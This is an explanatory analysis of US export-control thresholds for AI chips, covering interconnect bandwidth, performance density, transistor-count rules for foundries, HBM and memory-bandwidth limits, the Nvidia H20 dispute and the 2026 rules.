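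The main bottleneck in expert parallelism was InfiniBand, the network between servers, rather than NVLink, the link BIS had targeted. In practice, each H800 could send about 160 gigabytes per second over NVLink but at most 50 over InfiniBand, well below BIS's limit of 600. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink could pass each token on to an average of 3.2 experts per server without adding any delay. Sending a token to eight experts on four servers requires an average of only two per server, so NVLink had spare capacity.

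The DeepSeek-V3 run is good evidence that cutting NVLink speed by more than half did not stop a skilled team from training a leading model on about 2,000 chips. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so it is unknown how much faster they would have been. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took about 250 billion operations per token. Combined with the reported chip-hours, that figure implies that each H800 averaged about 390 trillion operations per second, a fifth of its FP8 peak. Slow links, memory traffic and the calculations that DeepSeek kept in formats longer than FP8 may each explain part of the shortfall. The chip-hours exclude earlier research and experiments, so they probably leave out much of the effort spent developing the workarounds.

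It is also unclear how well the same methods would work in clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which other companies use for training. DeepSeek's network design could have joined up to 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". IFP thinks that even this cluster probably broke a separate US rule on chips for supercomputers. The number of chips DeepSeek could use may have limited it more than the speed of the links between them.

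### Why BIS dropped the condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed link speed from its test for restricted chips in October 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release announcing the change, cites public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. In the new rule, BIS explained that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 parameters but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The H800 and the older A800 fit that description. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 14 months after the change, so BIS could not have relied on it, but the model suggests that BIS was right about the H800.

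When a public commenter asked for an exact definition of the aggregate transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry for restricted chips and had clarified the technical notes. But the revised entry contains no link speed, and BIS said in its press release that it had removed the parameter. The reply seems to be a mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. Only the lower tier kept a link speed, still at 150 gigabytes per second.

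The commenter had raised a real problem, because a link's speed depends on how it is measured. Zhao and colleagues give the H800's NVLink speed as 400, 200 and 160 gigabytes per second in different places. The first figure is the total for both directions, the second is for one direction, and the third is what programs achieve in practice.

The 2023 test joins its main conditions with "or", so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 needs a licence regardless of its interconnect bandwidth. The performance density condition also brought additional chips under the rule. The bandwidth condition in the 2022 rule had exempted powerful chips, and Patel and colleagues noted that removing it covered the A800 and H800, as well as rival products such as Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X.

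### The case for link limits today

Fast links could still be a good reason to restrict a weaker chip, even though slow links were a poor reason to exempt a powerful one. Fast links have become more valuable since 2023 because manufacturers now sell systems in which dozens of chips work almost as a single chip. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, joins 72 chips with links that carry 900 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction.

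Zhao and colleagues estimate what such links could do for the decode stage of DeepSeek-V3. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts (eight chosen ones and one that every token uses), as a list of about 7,000 numbers. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, so the chip has to move about 6 megabytes per layer:

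3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ≈ 6 million bytes

At 50 gigabytes per second, this takes 121 microseconds. Two batches take turns to calculate and communicate, which doubles the time per layer, so a token takes at least 14.76 milliseconds to pass through the model's 61 layers. That limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200, though nobody has measured this. Both limits assume that communication is the only bottleneck, but in real use, calculation often takes up most of the time when conversations are long. Even a much smaller gain would help developers as well as users, because reasoning models learn partly by generating many practice answers.

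DeepSeek already runs its models on large groups of linked chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes groups of 32 H800s for prefill and 144 for decode. The paper is mainly about a system that links 384 of Huawei's own chips. US limits on the interconnect bandwidth of exported chips would do little to stop Chinese manufacturers from building such systems.

Interconnect bandwidth partly returned as a criterion in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. A broader rule could likewise use interconnect bandwidth only to add chips to the controlled list. Requiring a licence for weaker chips with very fast links would make it harder to combine chips below the TPP threshold into a powerful supercomputer. Patel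 and colleagues also point out that the threshold leaves this gap, which BIS chose to address through performance density instead.

Another idea is to allow exports of chips that work well alone but that buyers cannot join into large clusters. Judging by DeepSeek's experience, the bandwidth limit would have to be far below 600 gigabytes per second and apply to every connection, including the one to the network card. With 50 gigabytes per second between servers, DeepSeek's communication took about as long as its calculation. At 5 gigabytes per second, communication would have taken ten times as long, and the main training phase would have lasted about a year and a half instead of 54 days. Developers would look for ways around such a limit, such as letting groups of chips train separately for longer before combining their results, though the model might then learn less from each step.

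A strict limit would also make large models harder to run. In FP8, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H800s. A buyer with isolated chips could not keep the whole model in fast memory, but could still run it slowly. Zhao and colleagues report that a server with a consumer graphics card, costing about $10,000, can produce nearly 20 tokens per second with the full model. A strict limit would therefore still let individuals run a capable model, but would make it much harder for a company to train the next one or serve millions of users.

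This separation would weaken as chips gain memory, because a model would fit on fewer of them. A strict limit could also slow harmless work on a single chip. The chip often uses the same PCI Express connection to reach the network and to fetch data from the computer's main memory, and during inference those fetches alone can use tens of gigabytes per second.

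## What does performance density prevent, and what does it leave open?

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its link-speed condition with one on performance density (TPP per square millimetre of die) to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four and sold each quarter as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of 3,956, well below the 4,800 threshold. But each would have a quarter of the H100's 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its performance density would be 19.4, the same as the whole chip's. A density threshold therefore covers the quarters as well as the original. It doesn't cover chips that have a low TPP because their design is old or inefficient, but a buyer would need far more silicon to build a cluster from those.

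### Two tiers of control

The 2023 rule divides restricted data-centre chips into two tiers. Exporters need a licence for chips in the stricter tier, and BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for China. This tier covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

The lower tier covers weaker or less dense chips that BIS thought "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. An exporter can ship these to non-military users in China without a licence if it notifies BIS first. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. One notice can cover repeated shipments under the same purchase order.

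| TPP | No licence or notice | Notice to BIS | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

The density threshold of 5.92 makes more sense alongside the TPP threshold of 4,800. A chip with exactly those values has 811 square millimetres of silicon, close to the maximum of 858 (26 by 33 millimetres) that standard lithography machines can expose. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 on a die of 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04. The stricter tier therefore covers the A100 and smaller chips with a similar performance density, down to about a third of its TPP.

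### Which silicon counts

BIS divides TPP by the "applicable die area", which includes the whole area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the channel that carries current stands up from the silicon surface, usually as a thin fin, instead of lying flat in it. This shape gives better control of the current. Most manufacturers switched to fins at the generation they call 16 or 14 nanometres.

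Memory dies and logic dies from older production lines don't count toward the chip's area. Otherwise, a manufacturer could lower a chip's performance density by adding a large piece of cheap, outdated silicon to the package. Stacking dies doesn't change the result, because the definition counts the area of each die, not the space the package takes up.

Huawei's 2019 Ascend 910, for example, has a top speed of 320 trillion FP16 operations per second and a main die of 456 square millimetres, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. That gives it a TPP of 5,120 and a performance density of 11.2. The package also contains a 16-nanometre input/output die. If that die's transistors are non-planar, as they normally are at 16 nanometres, its area counts too and the chip's density is lower.

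A square millimetre of 16-nanometre silicon therefore lowers performance density as much as a square millimetre from the most advanced production line, though it costs much less. A designer could, in principle, combine a small, very fast die with several hundred square millimetres of 16-nanometre silicon and stay below the density limits. BIS would probably object to a die that did nothing, but it would find it harder to exclude one that held extra memory or network circuits.

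### Designs that remain legal

To find how much silicon a chip needs to avoid both the licence and the notice, one divides its TPP by the density limit:

- just under 2,400 TPP, with density below 3.2: 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres;
- just under 4,800 TPP, with density below 1.6: 4,800 ÷ 1.6 = 3,000 square millimetres.

A die of 750 square millimetres fits within the lithography limit, but a chip with 3,000 square millimetres of die area needs at least four dies in one package, because three dies of the maximum size total only 2,574. The minimum die area doubles at 2,400 TPP, from 750 square millimetres just below that line to 1,500 just above it. This gives designers a reason to stay just below 2,400 TPP, as Nvidia's H20 does.

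Some older chips pass without changes. Nvidia's V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 815 square millimetres, so its density is only about 2.5.

The next table compares how many chips of each kind a buyer would need to match one H100's TPP, and how much silicon those chips would contain.

| Chip | Silicon per chip (mm²) | Chips needed | Total silicon (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (licence) | 814 | 1 | 814 |
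| Just under 4,800 TPP (notice) | 811 | 4 | 3,244 |
| Just under 4,800 TPP (no notice) | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 |
| Just under 2,400 TPP (no notice) | 750 | 7 | 5,250 |
| Just under 1,600 TPP, as dense as the H100 | 82 | 10 | 820 |

The last row shows the biggest gap in the rule. A tenth of an H100 has a TPP of 1,582, which is too low to be controlled at any density, and ten such chips contain hardly more silicon than one H100. The density condition therefore didn't end the workaround that worried BIS. A buyer could match an H100 with four efficient chips under a TPP threshold of 4,800 alone, and needs ten under the 2023 rule.

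Ten chips are harder to use than four because each one needs its own package, memory and connections. To match the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, a buyer would need about 20,300 chips of just under 1,600 TPP. DeepSeek's network design had room for only 16,384, though several small chips could share one network connection. Using more chips would hurt tensor parallelism most, because it requires chips to constantly exchange partial results. A group of eight H100s would become a group of 80 chips, and the delays would depend on the speed of the links between them.

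The 2023 rule doesn't require slow links for such chips when they go to China. It also doesn't add up the TPP of separate chips on a circuit board. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the controls as covering computers and assemblies that incorporate a controlled chip, so a board carrying ten uncontrolled chips is not covered. But a manufacturer could not avoid the controls by putting the ten dies in one package, because TPP is summed over all the processing units in an integrated circuit.

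The main obstacle may be commercial. A customer who can buy a large chip has little reason to want ten small ones, so a manufacturer would have to develop the small chip mainly for restricted countries. BIS could then lower the 1,600 threshold and leave the manufacturer with a product it couldn't sell.

### Spending more silicon for the same speed

A manufacturer that wants to sell a chip above 1,600 TPP without a licence or notice has to give it more silicon than it needs. The manufacturer can do this without designing a new die, by taking a large existing one and permanently disabling most of its arithmetic units. TPP falls, but the area stays the same because the definition counts the whole die, including the disabled parts. An H100 die would have to lose 85 percent of its throughput to get below 2,400 TPP. Its density would then be about 2.9, under the limit of 3.2.

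Larger dies mean fewer dies per wafer, the round slice of silicon on which factories print them. CSET calculates that a standard wafer holds 120 dies the size of the Ascend 910's main die. If Huawei shrank the die by 7.5 percent, to 422 square millimetres, the wafer would hold 131, or 9 percent more. The number rises faster than the area falls because smaller dies waste less space at the wafer's round edge. By a similar calculation, a wafer holds about 70 dies of 750 square millimetres. A company that used those dies for chips with a TPP of 2,400 would get about a sixth of the computing power per wafer that it would get from H100s.

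This matters most when factories are short of capacity. A company that uses a wafer for low-density chips for China can't use it for more profitable chips elsewhere. The penalty is smaller if the company has idle capacity, or if customers are willing to pay well for a chip's memory and software.

Tolerance for defects can also reduce the penalty. Larger dies contain more defects on average, and Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that designers include spare units to replace faulty ones. Nvidia's full Hopper design, for example, has 18,432 general-purpose cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but the products in their study use 16,896 or 14,592. A chip that needs only 15 percent of its matrix throughput can tolerate many more faults, so the manufacturer might be able to sell dies it would otherwise have thrown away.

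The additional silicon can also improve the chip. Designers can fill it with cache, a small, fast memory on the processor die that reduces how often the chip has to fetch data from main memory. Cache adds to die area but not to TPP, so it lowers performance density while bringing the chip's delivered performance closer to its peak. Huawei increased the largest cache on its Ascend chips from 32 megabytes in the first generation to 192 in the second, according to CSET, though for reasons unrelated to the density rule. Designers can also spread the same throughput over more units and run them at a lower clock rate, which usually saves electricity.

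Performance density does poorly on one of the tests for a good regulatory quantity, because a manufacturer can lower it without making the chip worse at AI work, as long as someone pays for the extra silicon. For chips between 1,600 and 4,800 TPP, the rule therefore works more like a tax than a ban.

Density thresholds also go out of date. The A100, released in 2020, has a density of 6.04, and the H100, released two years later, has 19.4. An AI chip made on a recent production line will exceed the 5.92 threshold unless its designer deliberately leaves silicon idle or uses it for something other than arithmetic. For new, efficient designs, the stricter tier therefore amounts to a TPP limit of 1,600. When BIS opened a path for some sales to China in January 2026, it set limits on other quantities rather than density. The law firm Pillsbury describes them as a TPP of 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth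 of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The policy allows BIS to consider sales of the H200, which has more than three times the density that triggers a licence.

### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

To spare consumer products, BIS treats chips more leniently if they are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. A chip for gaming computers needs no licence or notice if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or above, it needs only a notice.

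This exemption is more generous than anything BIS offers for data-centre chips. A gaming chip with a TPP just under 4,800 and the density of an H100 would need only 247 square millimetres of silicon, and four such chips would match an H100's TPP. Companies usually build and sell consumer products with slower memory and slower links than data-centre chips, which makes the products less suitable for large clusters, but the exemption doesn't require slower memory or links.

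Officials have to judge a chip's purpose from design documents, advertisements and product pages. A manufacturer can avoid mentioning data centres in its marketing, but hiding that it designed a chip for them would be harder. BIS seemed unsure that the exemption was precise enough, since it asked the public for technical parameters that would better distinguish harmless chips.

The exemption does not cover central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, if companies sell them for servers. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that some CPUs exceed the thresholds. Tesla's D1, which CSET counts as a CPU, and three models of Tachyum's Prodigy may need a full licence to export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appear to fall in the lower tier, so Intel would have to notify BIS.

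BIS probably didn't intend this. Its examples for the AI chip controls include graphics processors and several other types of chip but not CPUs, whereas its examples for the anti-terrorism controls do include CPUs. CPUs have reached the thresholds because their designers have added units for multiplying matrices. These units let a server run an AI model without sending data to a separate chip, which can save time and programming effort.

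The formula is also hard to apply to CPUs because manufacturers seldom publish how many operations per second a CPU performs. CSET had to calculate this by multiplying the number of cores by the operations each core performs per clock cycle and by the clock rate. But a CPU has a base clock rate and a higher "boost" rate, and BIS hadn't specified which to use.

The choice between base and boost clock rates can decide whether the rule applies. Take a CPU with 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and suppose it has 1,200 square millimetres of silicon. At a base rate of 2 gigahertz, its TPP is 2,097 and its density is 1.7, so it doesn't need a notice. At a boost rate of 3 gigahertz, its TPP is 3,146 and its density is 2.6, so it needs one. CSET couldn't calculate the density of some products because it couldn't find their die area.

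Exempting CPUs would also have a disadvantage, because Chinese companies could use them to run trained models and free their scarce AI chips for training new ones. But CSET expects that American companies would quickly adapt to the controls by disabling the matrix units in CPUs for China. It also warns that Chinese customers who fear losing access to American processors may switch to domestic ones. Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China, although this figure covers all its products. These drawbacks seem large for a control that BIS may have introduced by accident.

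### Counting transistors instead

Performance density is especially hard for foundries, the companies that manufacture chips for other firms, to use. A foundry knows the area of every die it makes, but it may not know how fast the finished chip will be. Contracts can forbid it from studying the customer's design, and even an engineer with the design file may struggle to work out the chip's performance, so a dishonest customer can understate it.

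*Moolenaar AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*, from the US House Select Committee on China, reports that Huawei obtained millions of dies for its Ascend chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 by using a company called Sophgo as a front. The dies were under export control, but the thresholds did little to stop the sales while TSMC didn't know what it was making or for whom.

In its 2023 rule, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this warning sign fell short. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance thresholds, and a customer could order dies just below the limit and have another company combine them in one package. CSET had also noted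 that few CPUs use HBM, so the warning sign would rarely apply to them.

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip in the stricter tier. They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company must confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

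Nobody has to count the transistors. BIS defines an approximate number:

approximate transistor count = transistors per mm² that the production process allows × die area in mm²

The foundry knows both figures and the packaging company knows how many dies go into the product, so the transistor count is much harder to falsify than TPP. For any given process, the transistor limit is also a limit on silicon area.

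The density rule therefore encourages designers to make chips larger, while the foundry rule encourages them to keep chips small. Suppose a production process allows 140 million transistors per square millimetre, so that the 30-billion-transistor limit corresponds to 214 square millimetres. A chip enlarged to 750 square millimetres to satisfy the density rule would have an approximate transistor count of 105 billion, and a foundry would have to presume that the chip needs a licence. A 200-square-millimetre chip with the H100's performance density would have a TPP of about 3,900, which puts it in the stricter tier, but its count of 28 billion would be low enough to overcome the presumption.

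The second chip would still legally need a licence, and a foundry that knew the chip's true performance could not ignore the requirement. But the example casts some doubt on BIS's view that a product below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Transistor count is a poor substitute for measuring performance and works best for deciding which unfamiliar customers deserve a closer look.

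The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since put more weight on who designs a chip. Its November 2026 rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in places where exports of AI chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, and it depends on where the designer or its parent company is based. For those designers, a low transistor count no longer gives the same assurance of access to a foundry. A Chinese company would have more trouble repeating Huawei's method, but a small, honest designer in an affected country also faces more obstacles, even if its chip has nothing to do with AI.

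### Performance per watt

Performance per watt divides a chip's throughput by the power it draws. Chinese authorities have used energy efficiency to influence which chips companies buy, and their 2025 guidance encouraged efficient chips in new data centres. An energy-efficiency standard sets a minimum to keep inefficient chips out of data centres, unlike the American maximum on performance density, which is meant to keep efficient chips out of China.

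A chip that satisfies the American rule can easily fail such a standard. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts, 400 for its arithmetic units and 300 for memory, links and everything else. If the manufacturer disables 85 percent of the arithmetic units, throughput falls by 85 percent but power falls only to about 360 watts, so the chip performs about 70 percent fewer operations per watt. Chinese officials could use an efficiency standard to discourage purchases of reduced American chips without naming any company.

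Performance per watt would have serious weaknesses as an export threshold. Owners can often change a chip's power limit and clock rate, but not its die area. A manufacturer could therefore ship a chip with inefficient settings to stay below the threshold, and the buyer could correct them later. Official power and speed ratings are also rough. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a chip's rated power is typically about two-thirds of the most it can draw, and that Nvidia bases its peak speeds on a boost clock that the chip can sustain only for a limited time.

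A fixed efficiency threshold would also become outdated almost as fast as one based on throughput. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power consumption of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 15 years, while their FP16 throughput has doubled every 1.43 years. At those rates, operations per watt double about every 1.6 years. An American limit on efficiency would therefore soon cover ordinary new chips, and a Chinese minimum would soon exclude very few of them.

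## Why did memory bandwidth become a controlled quantity?

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS adopted the October 2023 rule, and the chip stays within both the TPP and the performance density limits. It has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. Yet it can be faster than the H100 at generating a language model's answer, because it has more memory bandwidth, which none of the 2023 thresholds measured.

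| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| NVLink bandwidth, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 900 |

Nvidia cut the H20's computing throughput but kept almost everything else. US officials responded by restricting memory bandwidth from December 2024, first in memory sold on its own and then in finished chips.

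### How fast one chip can write

Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, that uses all of them for every token. During decode, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes from memory to produce one token for a single user. Dividing memory bandwidth by 70 gigabytes gives the highest speed each chip could reach:

- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second;
- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second.

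Arithmetic speed hardly matters here. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 140 billion operations. The H20 can do those in half a millisecond but needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights, so its matrix units are idle 97 percent of the time. The H100's matrix units are far larger and are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

The H20 is much slower than the H100 in prefill, when the model reads the prompt. A prompt of 10,000 tokens requires about 1.4 quadrillion operations, which take the H20 4.7 seconds and the H100 0.7 seconds. The H20 then writes each token 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it finishes first only if the answer is longer than about 1,200 tokens.

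### Many users and long conversations

Most companies that run a large model serve several users at once. Each added user increases the arithmetic a chip must do, but the time it takes to read the weights stays the same. Arithmetic replaces memory bandwidth as the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. If the conversations are short, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users.

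Long conversations make memory bandwidth more likely to be the limit again, because the chip also has to read each conversation's own stored data, known as the key-value cache. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 163,840 numbers per token. At one byte each, the cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up 1.6 gigabytes, and the chip reads all of it again for each new token.

The next table applies this to servers with eight chips. Each server handles as many conversations as fit in its memory alongside one copy of the model. The figures are upper limits for decode alone, in total tokens per second for all users. They assume the chips calculate in 8 bits, reach their peak speeds and lose no time in the links between them.

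| Length of each conversation | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 111,000 | 16,600 |
| 10,000 tokens | 14,600 | 14,200 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,450 | 1,770 |

With short conversations, arithmetic limits both servers, and the H100s are nearly seven times as fast. At 10,000 tokens, the two are about equally fast. At 100,000 tokens, memory bandwidth limits both, and the H20s are about a fifth faster. Whether TPP or memory bandwidth better describes a chip's value for inference therefore depends on how people use it.

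The need for memory bandwidth also depends on the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so serving a single user requires reading much less data from memory. This saving shrinks with more users, because their tokens use different groups of weights, called experts. If each token uses eight of a layer's 256 experts, chosen at random, 32 tokens together need about 64 percent of the experts, and 100 tokens need about 96 percent.

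Developers can also use software to reduce how much data the chip reads per token. They can store the weights in shorter formats, and they can use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. One reading of the weights can then yield several tokens. The check uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, and the H100 has more of these.

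### Why reasoning models raised the stakes

When BIS wrote its first thresholds, developers used most of their computing power to train models on existing text, which depends mainly on arithmetic. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, changed this because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A model of the size above needs at least 350 seconds to write 20,000 tokens for one user on an H20, and at least 418 seconds on an H100.

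Decode also became part of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write many attempts at a problem, then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is decode, while adjusting the weights is arithmetic-heavy. The two steps can run on different chips, so a company with many H20s and fewer stronger chips could write the attempts on the H20s and adjust the weights on the others. Developers also use finished models to write training text for new ones.

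A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, and if the attempts are short, arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth would limit the work. But attempts at hard problems tend to be long, and their caches fill the memory.

As evidence of a shift towards inference, IFP cites Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who estimated in February 2024 that inference made up 40 percent of the use of Nvidia's chips, up from 10 percent six or seven years before. It also cites analysts who expected inference to use 4.5 times as much computing power as training by 2026. Neither figure measures how much of the inference was decode, and people in the chip industry benefit from high forecasts.

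### The 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory

BIS first restricted memory as a component. In its rule in the Federal Register (2024), published on 5 December, it required a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China if the memory exceeded 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth of the package or stack ÷ its area

An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of about 819 gigabytes per second. The stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is nearly 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical GDDR6 chip, the kind of memory found on gaming cards, moves 64 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 0.4. The threshold lies between these two densities, and every HBM stack in production at the time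 exceeded it.

BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because a buyer could otherwise use more, smaller memory chips at little extra cost. It had added performance density for processors for the same reason. A manufacturer could in theory lower the density by putting a stack in a larger package. To avoid the control, an HBM3 stack would need a package of more than 400 square millimetres, about half the area of an H100's die, and space next to a processor is scarce. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry standard for HBM, so a manufacturer can't avoid the control just by departing from that standard.

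The HBM controls were meant to slow China's own production of AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. By default, BIS refuses licences for Chinese companies. An exception lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries send stacks below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to packaging plants in China. If the packaging company is Chinese, it must return the finished products to the exporter, which must compare the number of stacks sent and returned. If the two numbers differ by more than 1 percent and the exporter can't explain why, it must report the difference to BIS within 60 days.

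The control came late. According to IFP, news of the plan leaked almost six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply of HBM. *High-Bandwidth Memory*, a February 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that significant gaps in US policy on HBM are still helping China catch up.

One gap was in the rule itself. BIS exempted HBM that a manufacturer had already mounted beside a processor, provided that the package's main function was processing, because it considered the existing controls on finished chips sufficient. Those controls set limits on TPP and performance density, and the H20 was below both. A Chinese company that could no longer buy HBM for its own chips could therefore still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached.

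### The dispute over the H20

In April 2025, when Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than a million H20s, IFP urged the government to stop the shipments. It argued that the thresholds dated from a time when inference mattered less, and that the H20 was 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, which China could not buy. IFP added that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so each H20 used production capacity that could have served American customers.

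The 20 percent figure, which IFP took from the research firm SemiAnalysis, matches the H20's lead in memory bandwidth. It fairly describes decode when memory is the limit, but not inference in general. The H20 is almost seven times slower in prefill, and can be that much slower in decode when it handles many short conversations. IFP's argument is strongest for reasoning models, which generate long outputs and keep long caches.

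Nvidia's defence was mainly about competition. Huang argued in May 2025 that the export controls had failed because they had spurred Huawei and other Chinese companies to develop their own chips. That July, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, made the related argument that Chinese developers should keep using American technology, and he described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. That ranking makes sense by TPP, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100.

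IFP had already disputed that Huawei could fill the gap. It estimated that Huawei had components for only about a million Ascend 910C chips, and expected those chips to be slower at inference than the H20. This is a good reason to think a ban would have hurt Chinese developers in the short term, but a weaker answer to Huang, who was concerned about what Chinese manufacturers could build some years later.

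IFP proposed two ways to change the rules. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip that carries HBM of a kind already controlled as a component, which would need no new threshold. This rule would also cover weak chips with a single HBM stack, and it would miss chips that reach high bandwidth by using a lot of GDDR memory. Alternatively, BIS could add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and performance density, and update the threshold as technology changed.

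### The April 2025 limits

The government acted through a letter to Nvidia instead of a new public rule. US law lets BIS require a company to get a licence for certain exports by "informing" it of the requirement. The legal basis for the letter was a restriction on chips for Chinese supercomputers, not the thresholds for AI chips. Nvidia disclosed the letter shortly after IFP published its argument.

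The Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers about similar limits. By that account, a chip needed a licence if it reached any one of three values:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth;
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input-output bandwidth;
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined.

The H20 far exceeds the memory limit and the combined limit, but it would meet the input-output limit, with about 1,030 gigabytes per second (900 over NVLink and roughly 130 over PCI Express). The combined limit matters for chips that fall just below both the memory and input-output limits. Without it, such a chip could have almost 2,500 gigabytes per second of memory and input-output bandwidth in total.

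Private letters are a poor way to set such limits. A manufacturer that hasn't received one may not know the limits, and neither the public nor rival companies can check whether BIS treats everyone alike.

Three months after banning the H20, the administration reversed course and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

### The January 2026 rule

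Memory bandwidth entered the published rules for finished chips in January 2026, when BIS relaxed its review of chip exports to China. BIS now considers applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this a significant change and notes that the limits correspond roughly to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

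The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second and the MI325X about 6,000. Nvidia's B200, with 8,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 36,000, is over both limits. If Nvidia slowed only the B200's arithmetic or only its memory, the chip would still face a presumption of refusal.

The 6,500 limit is more than four times the 1,400 in the April 2025 limits because it sets the point at which BIS stops considering a licence, while 1,400 was the point at which a company that had received a letter needed one. The published rules still don't require a licence on the basis of memory bandwidth, so a new chip with the H20's TPP and density but twice its memory bandwidth would need one only if BIS had sent its maker a letter.

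This also limits BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips on the advanced AI list, which is defined by TPP and performance density, but not separate HBM. IFP places the H20 on a different, less restricted list. A data centre could therefore install large numbers of chips like the H20 without a licence under the November rule, however fast their memory.

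An applicant under the January rule has to give the Bureau of Industry and Security five technical figures for the chip:

- TPP;
- total DRAM bandwidth;
- interconnect bandwidth;
- the capacity of the DRAM packaged with the processor;
- peak power consumption at maximum TPP.

The exporter must explain any change in these since the chip's launch, and state how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States. It must also show that the exports won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. For each product, the total TPP it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half the total it has shipped to American customers. A chip sold only in China, such as Nvidia's H20, has no American sales, so its quota is zero. Manufacturers therefore can't use this path for chips they design specially for the Chinese market.

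The applicant must also certify that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs BIS's approval to pass on models trained on them to users not listed in the application.

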